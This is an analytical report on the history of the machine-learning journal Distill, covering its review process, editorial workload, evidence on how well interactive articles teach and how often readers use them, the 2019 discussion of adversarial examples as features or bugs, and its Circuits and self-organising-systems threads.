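# Distill as a Way to Publish Research: Interactive Articles, Threads and the Journal Model

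## What Distill was and how it produced an article

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed journal of machine learning research that operated from 2016 to 2021. It published web pages instead of PDFs, many of them interactive articles, which combine text with graphics, models or simulations that the reader can operate. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, founded the journal and edited it as volunteers. Arvind Satyanarayan, whose background was in data visualisation, joined them in 2018. Carter and Olah (2017) announced the launch in *Distill* on 20 March 2017 and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research (the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator) as collaborators.

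By then the journal had already been running informally for some months. The list of issues in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* runs from September 2016 to September 2021. The editors, burnt out and no longer sure a journal was the right form, had stopped taking submissions two months before the list ends.

The founders wanted researchers to get academic credit for building good visualisations and for explaining other people's results better than the original papers had. Such work earned little recognition, so researchers usually wrote a conventional "proxy paper" around it to give others something to cite. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* says this "multiplies effort and divides attention". In the essay that announced the hiatus, Distill (2021), the editors described the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing.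 The idea was that if a real journal published such work, the researchers who produced it could get the usual academic credit.

Olah had a personal stake in Distill. Olah had written explanations of deep learning on a personal blog, colah (2017). People had read them more than two million times, but Olah still worried that the work was somehow illegitimate. A blog's owner also gets most of the credit, which is awkward for co-authors. Distill would list authors and affiliations at the top, like any paper.

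In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) gave the wider problem that name and described it as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor." Researchers publish new results without digesting and explaining them. An author has to write a good explanation only once, but every reader of a bad one has to work through it separately, so the total effort grows with the size of the field.

Like other academic journals, Distill had an ISSN, gave its articles DOIs (permanent identifiers for citation) and was indexed by Google Scholar. Nielsen (2017), writing in *Distill* as a member of its steering committee, expected this to help authors get credit. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, was less impressed, pointing out in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) that thousands of journals and magazines go through the clerical step of getting an ISSN.

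Anderson's larger complaint was about Distill's independence. Carter and Olah had called it an independent organisation, but Anderson could find no record of it as a separate legal entity, and Google owned the web domain. Anderson counted 26 authors across ten published items, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 "have been editors". Anderson must have been counting bylines, because the breakdown attributes those 12 to three people, with six articles for Olah, five for Carter and one for Satyanarayan. Satyanarayan also became an editor only after publishing there. Even so, a journal has a conflict of interest to manage when its editors hold nearly half the bylines.

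### From submission to publication

Under the final rules on Distill's submission page, an author wrote the article in HTML, using a template that supplied the styling and standard academic features, and put it in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes. The repository could stay private during review. The author gave the reviewers' account access to it and emailed the editors.

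An editor then spent roughly one to four weeks deciding whether the submission looked like a fit. If it did, the editor brought in outside reviewers. This stage took about one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded. Reviewers wrote their comments as GitHub "issues", the numbered discussion threads that software projects use for bug reports. When an article was published, its repository became public and moved to Distill's account, and anyone could then read the reviews and the draft's history. If the work was rejected, the author chose whether to share them.

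Review continued after that. Readers could open new issues, which moderators oversaw. If an author left a significant issue unaddressed, the editors could display it in the margin of the article. Traditional journals publish letters and corrections for this purpose, but a reader of the paper can easily miss them.

The reviewers judged three things:

- **Advancing dialogue.** The article had to move the research community's discussion forward significantly. New results could do this, but so could a new perspective on known ones.
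- **Outstanding communication.** The standard was extremely high, and often, though not always, meant interactive media.
- **Scientific integrity.** Results had to be accurate, the high-level description had to match them, and the authors had to be open about weaknesses.

Unlike most research venues, the journal accepted pure exposition under the first criterion. The editors were especially interested in explorable explanations, which are interactive articles that teach an idea by letting the reader change its parameters and watch the result.

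Distill also prohibited dual submission. It would consider only articles that were substantially different from anything formally published elsewhere, and the editors were cautious even about work that had appeared informally. This rule followed from the adapter idea. If authors could put the "real" paper on a preprint server and send Distill the attractive version, the journal would become a place for blog posts that accompany papers, and its articles would earn no credit of their own. The rule meant that someone who put a hundred hours into a Distill article could not also publish substantially the same text as a conference paper.

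### The momentum article

Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) is the article that the editors themselves held up as an example, both in 2018 and in 2021. Its subject is a standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters w by taking repeated small steps downhill on a function f that measures the model's error. Momentum adds a short-term memory of earlier steps:

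zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

Here ∇f is the slope, α is the step size and β sets how much of the previous movement carries over. When β = 0, this is plain gradient descent. People often explain momentum by comparing it to a heavy ball rolling down a hill. Goh considers this true but incomplete, since it doesn't explain why momentum permits larger steps or why it creates oscillations of its own.

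Goh studies a bowl-shaped quadratic function, where the mathematics has an exact solution. The error splits into independent parts, one for each principal direction of the bowl. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how sharply the bowl curves that way. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the part with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. In directions where the bowl is nearly flat, that factor is close to 1, so the error shrinks very slowly.

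One of the interactive diagrams shows the total error as a stack of three such parts, with eigenvalues 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and gives the reader a slider for the step-size. Raising α makes the two shallow parts shrink faster. Past α = 1 the steep part starts to overshoot, and past 2 it grows. The best α makes the steepest and shallowest parts shrink at the same rate. Here it is about 1.98, just below the point where the error starts to grow. A later diagram adds a slider for β. The error now falls much faster, but it ripples on the way down. By Goh's formulas, cutting the remaining distance to the minimum tenfold in this example takes about 115 steps at the best settings without momentum and, in the long run, about 12 at the best settings with it.

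A static figure could show the three parts at one setting, or at four settings in four panels. It would not show how close a good setting is to a disastrous one, or let a reader find the point where the ripples begin. The diagrams can do both because, as David Rosenthal noted in *Distill* (2017), a post on the blog dshr, an implementation of the method itself drives them. He also noted that they keep working with the network connection switched off.

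This lets readers do things the author did not plan. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, one reader edited the code of the article's opening figure to allow fewer steps, and found it hard to get momentum to settle near the minimum within 50. The reader then ran a standard optimisation routine on the same function, and it converged after 34 evaluations. Another commenter fairly objected that the routine doesn't work on real neural networks, but they were discussing an experiment that one of them had run.

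The editors believed that building the diagrams also taught the author something. In their August 2018 editorial update (Distill, 2018), they wrote that turning a mental picture into a working interface exposed gaps in the author's thinking. The specific point they cited was that momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways". This fits a result in Goh's footnotes that once the components start to oscillate, their rate of convergence no longer depends on their eigenvalues. This is a single case reported by its publishers, so it is weak evidence about the format in general.

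Several people besides Goh worked on the article, according to its acknowledgements. Carter completely redesigned many of Goh's widgets, gave the figures a common look and made the page run faster. Olah gave feedback on everything from the structure to the alignment of equations. An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript. After publication, one reader caught an off-by-one error in an equation and another edited the whole text.

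Both rounds of review caught real mistakes, but the editors contributed much more than review. In the 2025 discussion, Olah recalled that they had spent "many tens of hours" on feedback for this article, and called it a best case for an article by an outside author. Olah did not remember the editors writing any code for it, but Goh, writing at the time, thanked Carter for "valuable optimizations to the page's performance".

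### Readers and citations by 2018

According to the same editorial update, Distill had published 12 papers by August 2018 and had drawn over a million unique readers and more than 2.9 million views. Its papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put the journal in the top 2% of those in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index, but called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly influential papers.

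The average of 23 citations could also mislead, because one or two popular articles could account for a large share of the roughly 276 citations to the twelve papers. Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints and other sources that the commercial index tends to leave out, so the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing.

The readership figures are harder to dismiss. Even if each of Distill's million readers had looked at only one article, the average would be about 83,000 readers per paper, which is a lot for technical work on machine learning. It is unclear how much of that audience came because Distill was a journal, since Olah's blog had passed two million reads without reviewers or an ISSN.

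### The hours behind each article, and the 2018 reform

Distill told prospective authors on its submission page that an article "often takes 100+ hours" to write and illustrate. This matched Olah's experience, since most posts on the old blog had taken 50 to 200 hours. At 100 hours each, the first 12 papers would have taken their authors 1,200 hours in total.

The demand on the editors' time was more unusual. Few machine learning researchers had the design skills that a Distill article needed, so the editors did unpaid work on a submission's diagrams, writing and structure, in addition to judging it. This report calls that work editorial mentorship. The 2018 update gives a figure of as much as 20 to 80 hours per article, and the hiatus essay reports more than 50 hours for some of the early ones.

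If all 12 papers had needed mentorship on the 2018 scale, it would have taken between 240 and 960 volunteer hours, or six to 24 full-time working weeks. This is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Editors had co-written several of the papers, which presumably needed less mentoring, although the editors then spent time writing them. The estimate also leaves out every submission that the editors helped with and then rejected. This omission could be large, because the update's figure of tens of hours is "per submitted article", not per published one. Also left out are the work of outside reviewers, the upkeep of the template, and the judging of the Distill Prize, an award for clear explanation. The prize had drawn 59 submissions, some of them entire lecture series, and the editors had not yet managed to award it.

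A few people with full-time research jobs did all of this work. By August 2018 the editors described themselves as "severely over-capacity". They had also found it nearly paralysing to mentor an author and then judge that author's paper, and some authors had slow, indecisive reviews as a result.

The update therefore removed mentorship from the review process. Editors would now consider only complete submissions and judge them as they stood. They also set up a procedure for appointing an outside "acting editor" when a paper posed a conflict of interest, and planned to recruit more editors. Articles already under review stayed under the old policy by default.

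In practice the editors never entirely stopped helping authors. Sam Greydanus, who published a Distill article about value learning after the reform, wrote in a commentary, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, that the editors "spent a lot of time teaching me the skills" the article required. Greydanus recommended the journal but warned that both writing and review would take about twice as long as for a conference paper. The hiatus essay says that the editors had cut back on mentorship over the years, but that each article still took significant work.

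## The 2020 case for interactive articles and the evidence behind it

In September 2020 Distill published *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), which set out to explain why interactive articles might teach people better than static ones. Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen, Jeffrey Heer and Polo Chau, from Georgia Tech and the University of Washington, collected more than sixty interactive articles by newspapers, researchers and independent designers. They identified the techniques used in these articles and matched them to published findings on education, journalism, data visualisation and how people use computers.

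In a later Storybench interview, *How interactive, visual storytelling helps readers better retain information*, Hohman said that the survey was not exhaustive and that the team chose the examples they thought most representative. This is a reasonable way to show what designers do, but it can't show how often a technique works, because nobody collected the articles that failed.

The article reports no new experiment, and Hohman's publication page lists it as an "Invited Commentary". Conlen's doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021), reprints most of the text and traces it to a workshop paper rejected by CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The authors also had a stake in the format's success. Conlen and Heer had built Idyll, a language for writing interactive articles, and Conlen and Hohman had helped found a magazine to publish them.

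### The five affordances

An affordance is something a medium lets its author or reader do, such as running a simulation inside the page. Hohman and colleagues name five affordances that they think give interactive articles an advantage.

They call one of these "connecting people and data", which covers animation, attractive design and games. In a *New York Times* story about race and income, each moving dot stands for one of 10,000 men who grew up in rich families, and readers watch where the men end up. The article argues that this helps learning because people like attractive material more and so spend longer on it, and both time spent and positive emotion predict how much people learn. It takes these links from separate studies, which is weaker evidence than a single study that followed readers through every step. In one study it cites, drawing data points as little people instead of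 circles did not make readers more empathetic, which shows that designers can guess wrong about emotion.

"Making systems playful" means giving the reader a working model of a system. In a FiveThirtyEight article on prison sentences, readers move the risk threshold that decides who gets parole and see the results. The learning research cited in support is the "multimedia principle", which holds that people learn better from words and pictures together than from either alone. This is a good reason to put diagrams in an article, but a textbook with decent figures satisfies the principle too, so it isn't evidence for letting readers adjust a model.

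"Personalising reading" means adapting the text to the reader. In another *New York Times* piece, readers enter their birthplace and year of birth to see how much hotter the town has become. The paper cites research in which personalised material increased both engagement and learning. It also includes "segmenting", or dividing material into small pieces, under this heading because readers who can pause and replay set their own pace. Several experiments found that learners did better with segmented material.

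"Reducing cognitive load" mostly means hiding details until the reader asks for them. In a tutorial on image filters, the reader points at part of a photograph and sees the arithmetic for that spot, so the page doesn't have to print all the sums. The main support for this benefit is a design rule from visualisation research, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The rule is sensible, but it is not a finding about learning, and the segmenting experiments would have been better support.

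The remaining affordance, "prompting self-reflection", has the most direct evidence behind it.

### Guessing before seeing the data

In 2015 the *New York Times* published a chart of how family income predicts children's chances of going to college, but left the line for readers to draw. Readers drag the cursor across the chart to draw a guess, then see the real line on top of it. They can also see what other people guessed. The newspaper reused the format, called "You Draw It", for drug overdoses and for Barack Obama's record as president. The 2020 article included its own version about carbon dioxide emissions.

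The theory behind it is "self-explanation", the idea that students who explain material to themselves as they study tend to learn more. To draw the line, a reader has to commit to a guess about how income and college are related, which a static chart doesn't require. The gap between the guess and the data then shows the reader where the guess was wrong.

According to Conlen's summary of a 2017 study by Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, prompting readers with a visualisation got them to explain the data to themselves and improved their recall of it. Their follow-up study did not establish that seeing other people's guesses helps recall. Hohman told Storybench that the gain in retention was "moderate", and called this a rare case of such a technique being used outside the laboratory.

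*Telling stories with data* (2023), a systematic review, reports that Heyer and colleagues asked people for their prior beliefs alongside a visualisation and found no increase in attitude change. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023) also describes earlier work in which people predicted the data beforehand, with no significant effect on their attitudes. These may be the same experiment, so they shouldn't be counted as two separate null results. They don't contradict the recall result, since a reader can remember the numbers and keep the same opinion.

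Recall matters more than persuasion for a machine learning journal, but a researcher who reads about a method usually wants to use it, which takes more than remembering the shape of a line. Newspaper readers also already have beliefs about income and college, while someone new to momentum has no particular expectation of the error curve, so the guess they draw might be little more than a scribble.

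### From single techniques to whole articles

Even if each of these techniques works in a laboratory, an article that combines six of them may not work on the web. Participants in an experiment do what the experimenter asks, but web readers can ignore the quiz, skip the simulation or leave. The techniques might also distract readers from each other.

Testing an interactive article also requires choosing what to compare it with. Conlen's thesis mentions a critique that many positive results in animation research may have arisen because the animated and static versions differed in content. Later research, co-written by Heer, did find that animated transitions help people follow a change from one chart to another, so the critique doesn't rule out every benefit of animation. But it applies fully to Distill. If readers learn more from a Distill article than from a conference paper, the reason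 might be the hours its authors and editors put into it rather than its interactive diagrams. A fair test would keep the text, replace each interactive diagram with the best static panels a good designer could make, and give both versions to similar readers.

The studies of complete articles that Hohman and colleagues cite do not directly test whether readers understand an interactive article better than a static one. McKenna and colleagues found that people largely preferred stories they could step or scroll through to traditional static articles. Zhi and colleagues measured comprehension and found it was better with a slideshow than with vertical scrolling, but they compared two layouts rather than an interactive article with a static one.

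The authors acknowledged this gap. Their introduction says they will show how designers boost learning "compared to static alternatives", but the abstract on Hohman's page says "we do not know that much about them". The conclusion describes the direct evidence as limited, partly because large publishers won't share their figures. A footnote adds that multimedia studies often show large gains in transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new problem. This is the article's best reason for optimism, but the evidence is about components of interactive articles rather than the articles as a whole.

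### How many readers touch the controls

Almost all the benefits specific to interactive articles depend on the reader interacting with them. The best-known evidence that readers don't interact comes from the *New York Times*, whose graphics department had made many of the examples that Hohman and colleagues admired.

In 2016 Archie Tse, deputy graphics editor at the *New York Times*, gave a talk called "Why We Are Doing Fewer Interactives". The Mario Blog's *Interactive graphics* (2016) quotes its main observation: "Readers just want to scroll." When the *Times* put material behind tabs, sliders and step-by-step buttons, readers weren't getting to all of it. Tse advised designers to assume that nobody will ever see a tooltip, and to make something spectacular happen if the reader has to click. Interactive graphics were also expensive to make work on every kind of device. The *Times* would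 still make them, but the bar was now "VERY high".

A claim also circulated that 85% of the newspaper's online readers ignored interactive graphics. Gregor Aisch, who had measured the figure, objected in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* (2017). He explained that 85% of readers had not clicked one prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015, but they had not ignored the graphics themselves. Aisch had mentioned the figure in a talk, and it then passed through another talk and a blog post before reaching a design magazine.

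Aisch agreed with Tse that designers should not hide anything crucial behind a click, but argued that 15% of readers "aren't nobody". When the *Times* charted election results in 20 European countries, it added tooltips with party names and vote shares. Keen readers used them to check the data and found so many mistakes that the graphic set what Aisch called a sad record for corrections. Aisch believed that nobody would have spotted the errors without the tooltips, which made the graphic more accurate for everyone even though only a minority used them.

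Distill reported a similar figure for its own articles. Some of them linked to in-browser notebooks, pages of code that reproduced a diagram and let readers change it. By August 2018, over 6,000 readers had opened one, or around 3% of those who had viewed those articles. Opening a notebook is a much bigger step than dragging a slider, so this is weak evidence of how many people used the diagrams. The count is also more impressive than the percentage, since few research papers have 6,000 people open their code.

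The most detailed data comes from Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*. Two of the three also co-wrote the 2020 article. They recorded what readers did in three interactive articles about musical rhythm, guitar tuning, and dimensionality reduction, a family of methods for plotting complicated data in two dimensions. They used Idyll, which tracks every value a reader can change, so they could log each change along with scrolling and time. To reach ordinary readers, they announced the articles on sites like Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. The table gives the results from Conlen's thesis. Everything below the first row covers desktop readers only, since many features didn't work on phones.

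| | *Beat Basics* | *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | *How To: Tune a Guitar* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions, all devices | 10,000 | 7,055 | 55,193 |
| Median time on page | 86 seconds | 116 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Reached the end | 73% | 76% | 45% |
| Use of the main feature | 85% played a rhythm | Median of 4 artworks inspected | Median of 22 string plucks |
| Use of a secondary feature | 54% used a link in the text that plays a rhythm | Median of 0 slider movements | 14% played an example of beat frequencies |

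These figures are much higher than 15%, at least for the features at the centre of each article. Readers of a guitar-tuning article played the guitar but used the optional extras much less, and only 2% adjusted the beat frequencies. This fits what Tse and Aisch had recommended.

Some of the interaction was probably accidental, however, because a guitar string sounded whenever the cursor passed over it, and the rhythm wheels also responded to hovering. Tuning all six strings is hard to do by accident, and only 23% of desktop readers and 6% of phone readers did it. The readers were also people who had followed a link to an interactive article, often from a community that likes such articles.

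Readers' use of the slider in the dimensionality reduction article should worry a journal like Distill. Of the three articles, this one was the closest to Distill's own work, and its slider let readers adjust a parameter of the plot, as an explorable explanation is supposed to. More than half of the readers never touched it. Many of those who did dragged it to one end, and only about 5% alternated between moving it and inspecting the artworks to see what had changed. Conlen and colleagues concluded that the slider had not worked as well as intended. One of the article's authors had remarked that if the readings clustered at two values, a button might have been better.

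None of this measures learning, because someone who plucks a string 22 times in 78 seconds might have learned to tune a guitar or might just have been having fun.

### Interaction as a cost

Andy Matuschak makes a more basic objection in *Interaction is a cost center in interface design*. He co-wrote *Quantum Country*, an online textbook with built-in memory tests that Hohman and colleagues hold up as an example of the medium, but he regards every interaction as "a tax to be avoided". Ideally, someone who opens a chart with a question would see the answer just by looking. Every button and filter adds work, which is worthwhile only when there is too much information to show at once.

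Matuschak quotes a 2006 essay by the designer Bret Victor in support. Victor argued that an interactive graphic makes readers act before they know what is worth asking for. He added that they must also learn how to operate it and can get lost in it. Five years later he wrote the essay "Explorable Explanations", so he evidently didn't think these problems ruled out the format.

The objection is strong against sliders that readers must move just to find a fact, but weaker when readers are meant to learn how something changes, as with the step-size slider in the momentum article.

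A related doubt is whether such diagrams help anyone think, or only display what the author had already worked out. In 2018 the editors claimed that building the momentum diagram exposed gaps in its author's thinking, which partly answers this doubt. If this holds generally, part of the benefit comes before publication and doesn't depend on readers interacting with the diagram. But an author could get that benefit from a rough private version, without the weeks of polishing that a published one needs.

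### What the format costs, and a magazine that tried to pay

Hohman and colleagues argue that interactive articles are still rare, despite their benefits, mainly because making one is closer to building a website than to writing a blog post. It takes writing, design and programming, and few people can do all three. Even to fix a sentence in the 2020 article, someone had to copy its code with git, install software from the command line and edit HTML. Researchers also have little reason to make one when they could spend the time on another paper, a problem Distill had tried to solve by being a journal.

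Accessibility is another problem. A blind reader may get nothing from a diagram that a sighted reader drags around, and making the diagram work with screen-reading software takes extra programming. According to Conlen's thesis, some scrolling effects give people motion sickness. Large pages are slow or too expensive to load on a poor mobile connection. "Communicating with Interactive Articles" suggests captions, spoken text and turning data into sound, but calls accessibility an open challenge.

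Changes in web technology can also break an interactive article's code within a few years. The thesis shows what readers lose when only the static parts survive. It reprints the 2020 article as a PDF, with still pictures in place of the interactive diagrams. Many captions begin "In the interactive version of this figure" and describe what the reader could have done.

The authors had already tried to address some of these problems in The Parametric Press, a digital magazine whose first issue came out in May 2019. Conlen and Hohman report in *Launching the Parametric Press* that they received 34 proposals, accepted seven and published six. They asked for ideas instead of finished articles, then helped contributors with writing, design and code for about three months. Distill's editors had removed much the same kind of help from their review process in 2018. The contributors ranged from people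 who had never programmed to a particle physicist at CERN, and each received between $500 and $1,000. The issue had drawn about 150,000 views by the time of the report.

The magazine made an archive copy of each article when it published it. Readers can download the copy through a link at the top of the page as a WARC file, a standard format for storing web pages, and play it back even if the magazine's website has disappeared. They still need software that can open WARC files and run the old code.

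Conlen later built Fidyll, a tool that produces an interactive article, a static version, slides and a video from one source file, along with a low-motion web page for readers who need it. The static version loses the interaction but is more likely to last.

Hohman and colleagues propose more outlets with clear submission procedures and editorial standards. Conlen adds that funders should pay for this work and that academics should accept it as a real contribution. Their best example is Omar Shehata, who had wanted for years to write an interactive explanation of the JPEG image format and did so for The Parametric Press, to wide acclaim. But the magazine also gave its authors technical help, editing and money, so Shehata's success doesn't show that a lack of outlets was the main obstacle, and less than a year after the proposal Distill's own editors decided that it wasn't.

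## Two experiments in format: the discussion article and the thread

Besides interactive diagrams, Distill's editors tried two formats meant to get researchers to criticise each other's work in public and publish their own in smaller pieces. In a discussion article, invited researchers comment on one published paper and its authors reply. A thread collects short, early-stage articles and expert comments on one narrow topic and grows over time. Distill seems to have run only one discussion article, in 2019, followed by two threads from 2020.

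### The paper under discussion

An adversarial example is an input, often a photograph, that someone has altered very slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. For example, a model might label an altered photograph of a dog as a plane, even though a person still sees a dog. Many researchers treated these errors as a flaw in the models that better training would eventually remove.

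In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT offered a different explanation in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". They argued that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict what the photograph shows. They called these patterns "non-robust features" because a tiny alteration can reverse them. A model trained to be as accurate as possible will learn them, and an attacker can then alter them to make the model misclassify the photograph.

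Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph so that an existing model would put it in the next class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, every new label is wrong. But a fresh model trained on these photographs classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help distinguish the classes in real photographs.

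The result was surprising, and the field is prone to results that don't hold up. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers in the field have to play both attacker and defender, and that even careful ones can use a weak attack by accident.

### How the discussion worked

Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on a blog, had suggested the format to Distill. Olah ran the discussion and edited the comments, and Ludwig Schubert put the pages together. They found some commenters who were already trying to understand the MIT results, and approached others as experts on the subject. Six people wrote six comments, with Gabriel Goh writing two and Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks writing one together. The MIT authors replied to each, and everyone had a chance to respond before the final version came out on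 6 August 2019, three months after the paper.

Each comment had its own DOI and citation details, so a commenter could list it as a publication. The editors gave a similar reason for organising a forum instead of leaving everyone to write blog posts. They hoped it would give more researchers "license to invest energy" in other people's work and ensure that all sides could answer.

Some commenters spent weeks on it. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reproduced the experiment with wrong labels using their own code. Nakkiran found that the effect was easy to reproduce and didn't depend much on the settings. He also partly replicated a separate MIT experiment, in which ordinary training on a specially built dataset produced models that resist attack. No attempt at replication failed. The editors attributed this largely to the MIT authors' release of their code, models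 and data.

Goh also tested a rival explanation, that the alterations were introducing faint traces of ordinary, robust features and the new model was learning from those. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), he trained a simple linear model on only ten features, all of which he could prove were robust. The MIT authors had made two versions of their mislabelled collection. Trained on the version with wrong labels chosen at random, Goh's model reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, so some leakage had occurred. Trained on the version that moved every photograph to the next class, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh advised caution about the random version but concluded that the other supported the MIT thesis.

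The remaining comments widened the subject. Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that researchers should study robustness to many kinds of change in the data, not just tiny malicious ones. Eric Wallace showed that a model can also learn from another model's ordinary mistakes. Reiichiro Nakano found that robust models are better at style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. The MIT authors answered Nakano with new experiments that measured how robust the individual layers of several networks were.

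### Nakkiran's bugs

Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. The standard attack alters a photograph step by step in whatever direction makes the model more confident of the wrong answer. Nakkiran suspected that this would naturally add real features of the wrong class. For instance, planes usually appear against blue sky, so altering a photograph of a dog to make the model label it a plane might make the picture slightly bluer.

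To avoid this, he trained ten more models of the same design from different random starting points. His attack looks for an altered photograph x that minimises

L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where f is the model under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, and L is large when a model is far from giving the label in question. The attack has to fool f while leaving the other ten correct. Anything that all the models would recognise as a sign of a plane is therefore no use to it, and what remains should be a quirk of f alone.

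Nakkiran then tried his altered photographs on a newly trained model and repeated the MIT experiment with them. The table gives his results for attacks that limit how much any one pixel can change.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the model under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained model the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered photographs: accuracy on the true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
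| After training on the altered photographs: agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His attack worked almost as well on its target model, but it hardly ever transferred to another. A model trained on the resulting images learned the shifted labels, as a person would, and nothing useful about real photographs. Attacks that limit the total change to the picture had similar results.

Nakkiran also built a toy problem without any non-robust features. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can tell the black pictures from the white ones even after very large alterations. But after a neural network had trained until it memorised even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse its answer on almost every test picture. Nakkiran concluded that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how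 you find them", and that both kinds exist.

The MIT authors agreed with nearly all of this and took it as support for their position. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make. They had meant that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs will not get rid of them all. They thanked Nakkiran for identifying a natural misunderstanding, which the words "Not Bugs" in their title had encouraged, and promised to clarify the paper.

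They then argued that his result strengthened their case. If attacks transfer between models because the models share real features, then an attack without such features should neither transfer nor teach a new model anything, and Nakkiran's attack did neither. When they added his dataset to their paper's graph relating these two properties, it fell on the existing trend line.

This is a fair argument, and the two positions are compatible, but the practical lesson changed. Readers of the paper's title might have thought that dealing with non-robust features would solve the problem, and Nakkiran's toy example shows that it would not.

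The exchange also left some questions open. The MIT authors replied that models trained on their shifted collection rely more on the hidden features than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures agree with this when the attack limits total change (33.2% against 27.3%), but the standard attack gives the opposite result in the table above. The MIT authors did not discuss the difference. Nakkiran had also called their definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because under it every dataset would have such features. They did not answer this directly, although they told Goh that a more precise theory was an important direction for future research.

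### Would it work for other papers?

For this paper, the discussion article did better than ordinary peer review usually does, since reviewers rarely rerun the experiments and readers rarely see the arguments. Readers could see Nakkiran's objection with the reply directly below it, which would have been hard to arrange across several blogs. The editors later drew a lesson from this about how much effort reviewers will put in.

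But it is only one paper, and close to an ideal one for a discussion article. It had a provocative title, a surprising result, public code and authors who were willing to run new experiments in reply. Researchers were already arguing about it, and some of the commenters had started work before Distill contacted them. Most papers have none of these advantages, and if an editor asked six experts to spend weeks on a typical conference paper, all six would probably refuse.

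The editors also found some of their best critics among people they already knew. Goh and Nakkiran, who wrote half the comments and did the main replications, both had OpenAI affiliations and thanked Olah for help. Goh credited Carter with starting the leakage project, and the two commenters thanked each other for technical discussions. Their code was independent, and there is no reason to doubt their numbers, but a journal without such connections would have a harder time finding critics like them.

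The editors hoped to run more discussion articles, but in 2020 they turned to a different format.

### How a thread worked

Threads were for work that was too narrow or too unfinished for a full Distill paper. Besides the articles and comments, each thread had an open Slack channel where anyone could join the discussion or propose an article. The thread's previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The editors hoped for faster, more continuous publishing and wider participation. They described a thread as part Twitter thread, part academic workshop and part essay collection. They wrote that it was "possible they're a great format, and also possible they're terrible", and planned to try two threads and then reconsider.

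The Circuits thread began in March 2020 with the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It proposed to work out what each neuron in InceptionV1 responds to and how the connections between neurons produce that response. InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, which are small computing units that pass signals to each other. *Zoom In* made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks contain features people can understand, that the connections between these features form understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

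The thread could publish articles on topics too narrow for most conferences. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021), for example, covers 15 neurons in one layer of a network. They respond when a picture is finely textured on one side and smooth on the other. This often happens where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background, and later layers use the signal to find the edges of objects. The article traces how the network builds these detectors and reports similar ones in three other networks.

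Distill's second thread was about self-organising systems. Its stated aim was to bring machine learning researchers and developmental biologists together (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020, *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems*). Its main tool is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same learned rule and respond only to their neighbours. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), such a grid grows a picture from a single cell and can regrow parts that the reader damages. In the follow-up, *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), the cells that make up a handwritten digit collectively identify it. *Self-Organising Textures* (2021) applied the method to patterns.

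The growing automata article was not written for a thread. Distill published it in February 2020 with an ordinary article number, then published the thread's page in August, on the same day as the digits article. So at least one of the thread's articles is an example of what Distill's normal process could produce.

### What the threads produced

| | Circuits | Self-organising systems |
|---|---|---|
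| Articles | 9 | At least 3 |
| Period | March 2020 to April 2021 | From February 2020 |
| Outside comments | At least 1 | None on the thread's page |
| Authors | 9 | 5 |
| Authors from outside the main organisation | 2 (main organisation: OpenAI) | At least 1 (main organisation: Google) |

The number of articles is the most encouraging result. The journal had published only 12 papers by August 2018, and the Circuits thread alone added nine in 13 months. Three of them came out within nine days in early 2021. However, most had the same few authors, and the articles were not rough notes. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for example, has 15 numbered figures.

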